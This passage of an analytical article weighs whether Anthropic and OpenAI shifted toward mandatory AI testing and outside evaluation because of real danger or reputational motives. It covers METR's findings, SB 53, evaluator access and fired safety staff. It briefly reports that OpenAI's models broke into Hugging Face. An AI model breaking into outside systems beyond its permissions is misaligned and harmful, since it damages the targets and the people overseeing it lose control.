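Both companies say they changed their positions because AI had become more dangerous. Amodei pointed in June to the cyberattack abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and Lehane in September to a "recent jump in capabilities". METR's November report gives this explanation some outside support, since it found faster progress at Anthropic from late 2025 onward. That support is limited because METR's estimate of the pace on one benchmark index falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes other developers' models, and because faster progress is not the same as greater danger.

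The dates fit Anthropic's account well. The company held back from asking for mandatory tests in 2024 because it did not know what to test, and asked for them once it thought it knew. METR was working in Anthropic's offices before the public alarm of September. OpenAI's account fits its request to strengthen SB 53, which came a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already backed the Illinois audits by May, so the break-in cannot explain that decision.

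Concern for its reputation would have led OpenAI to act at about the same times. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that, after the break-in, the SB 53 request could help the company show regulators and investors that it favored safe development. OpenAI's actions after it made its promises make the two motives easier to tell apart. It slowed Astra and paused some training, which was expensive, and it now lets assessors publish on better terms than in 2025. But it gave them much less access than Altman had promised.

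OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was backing away from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI says the access will grow. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.
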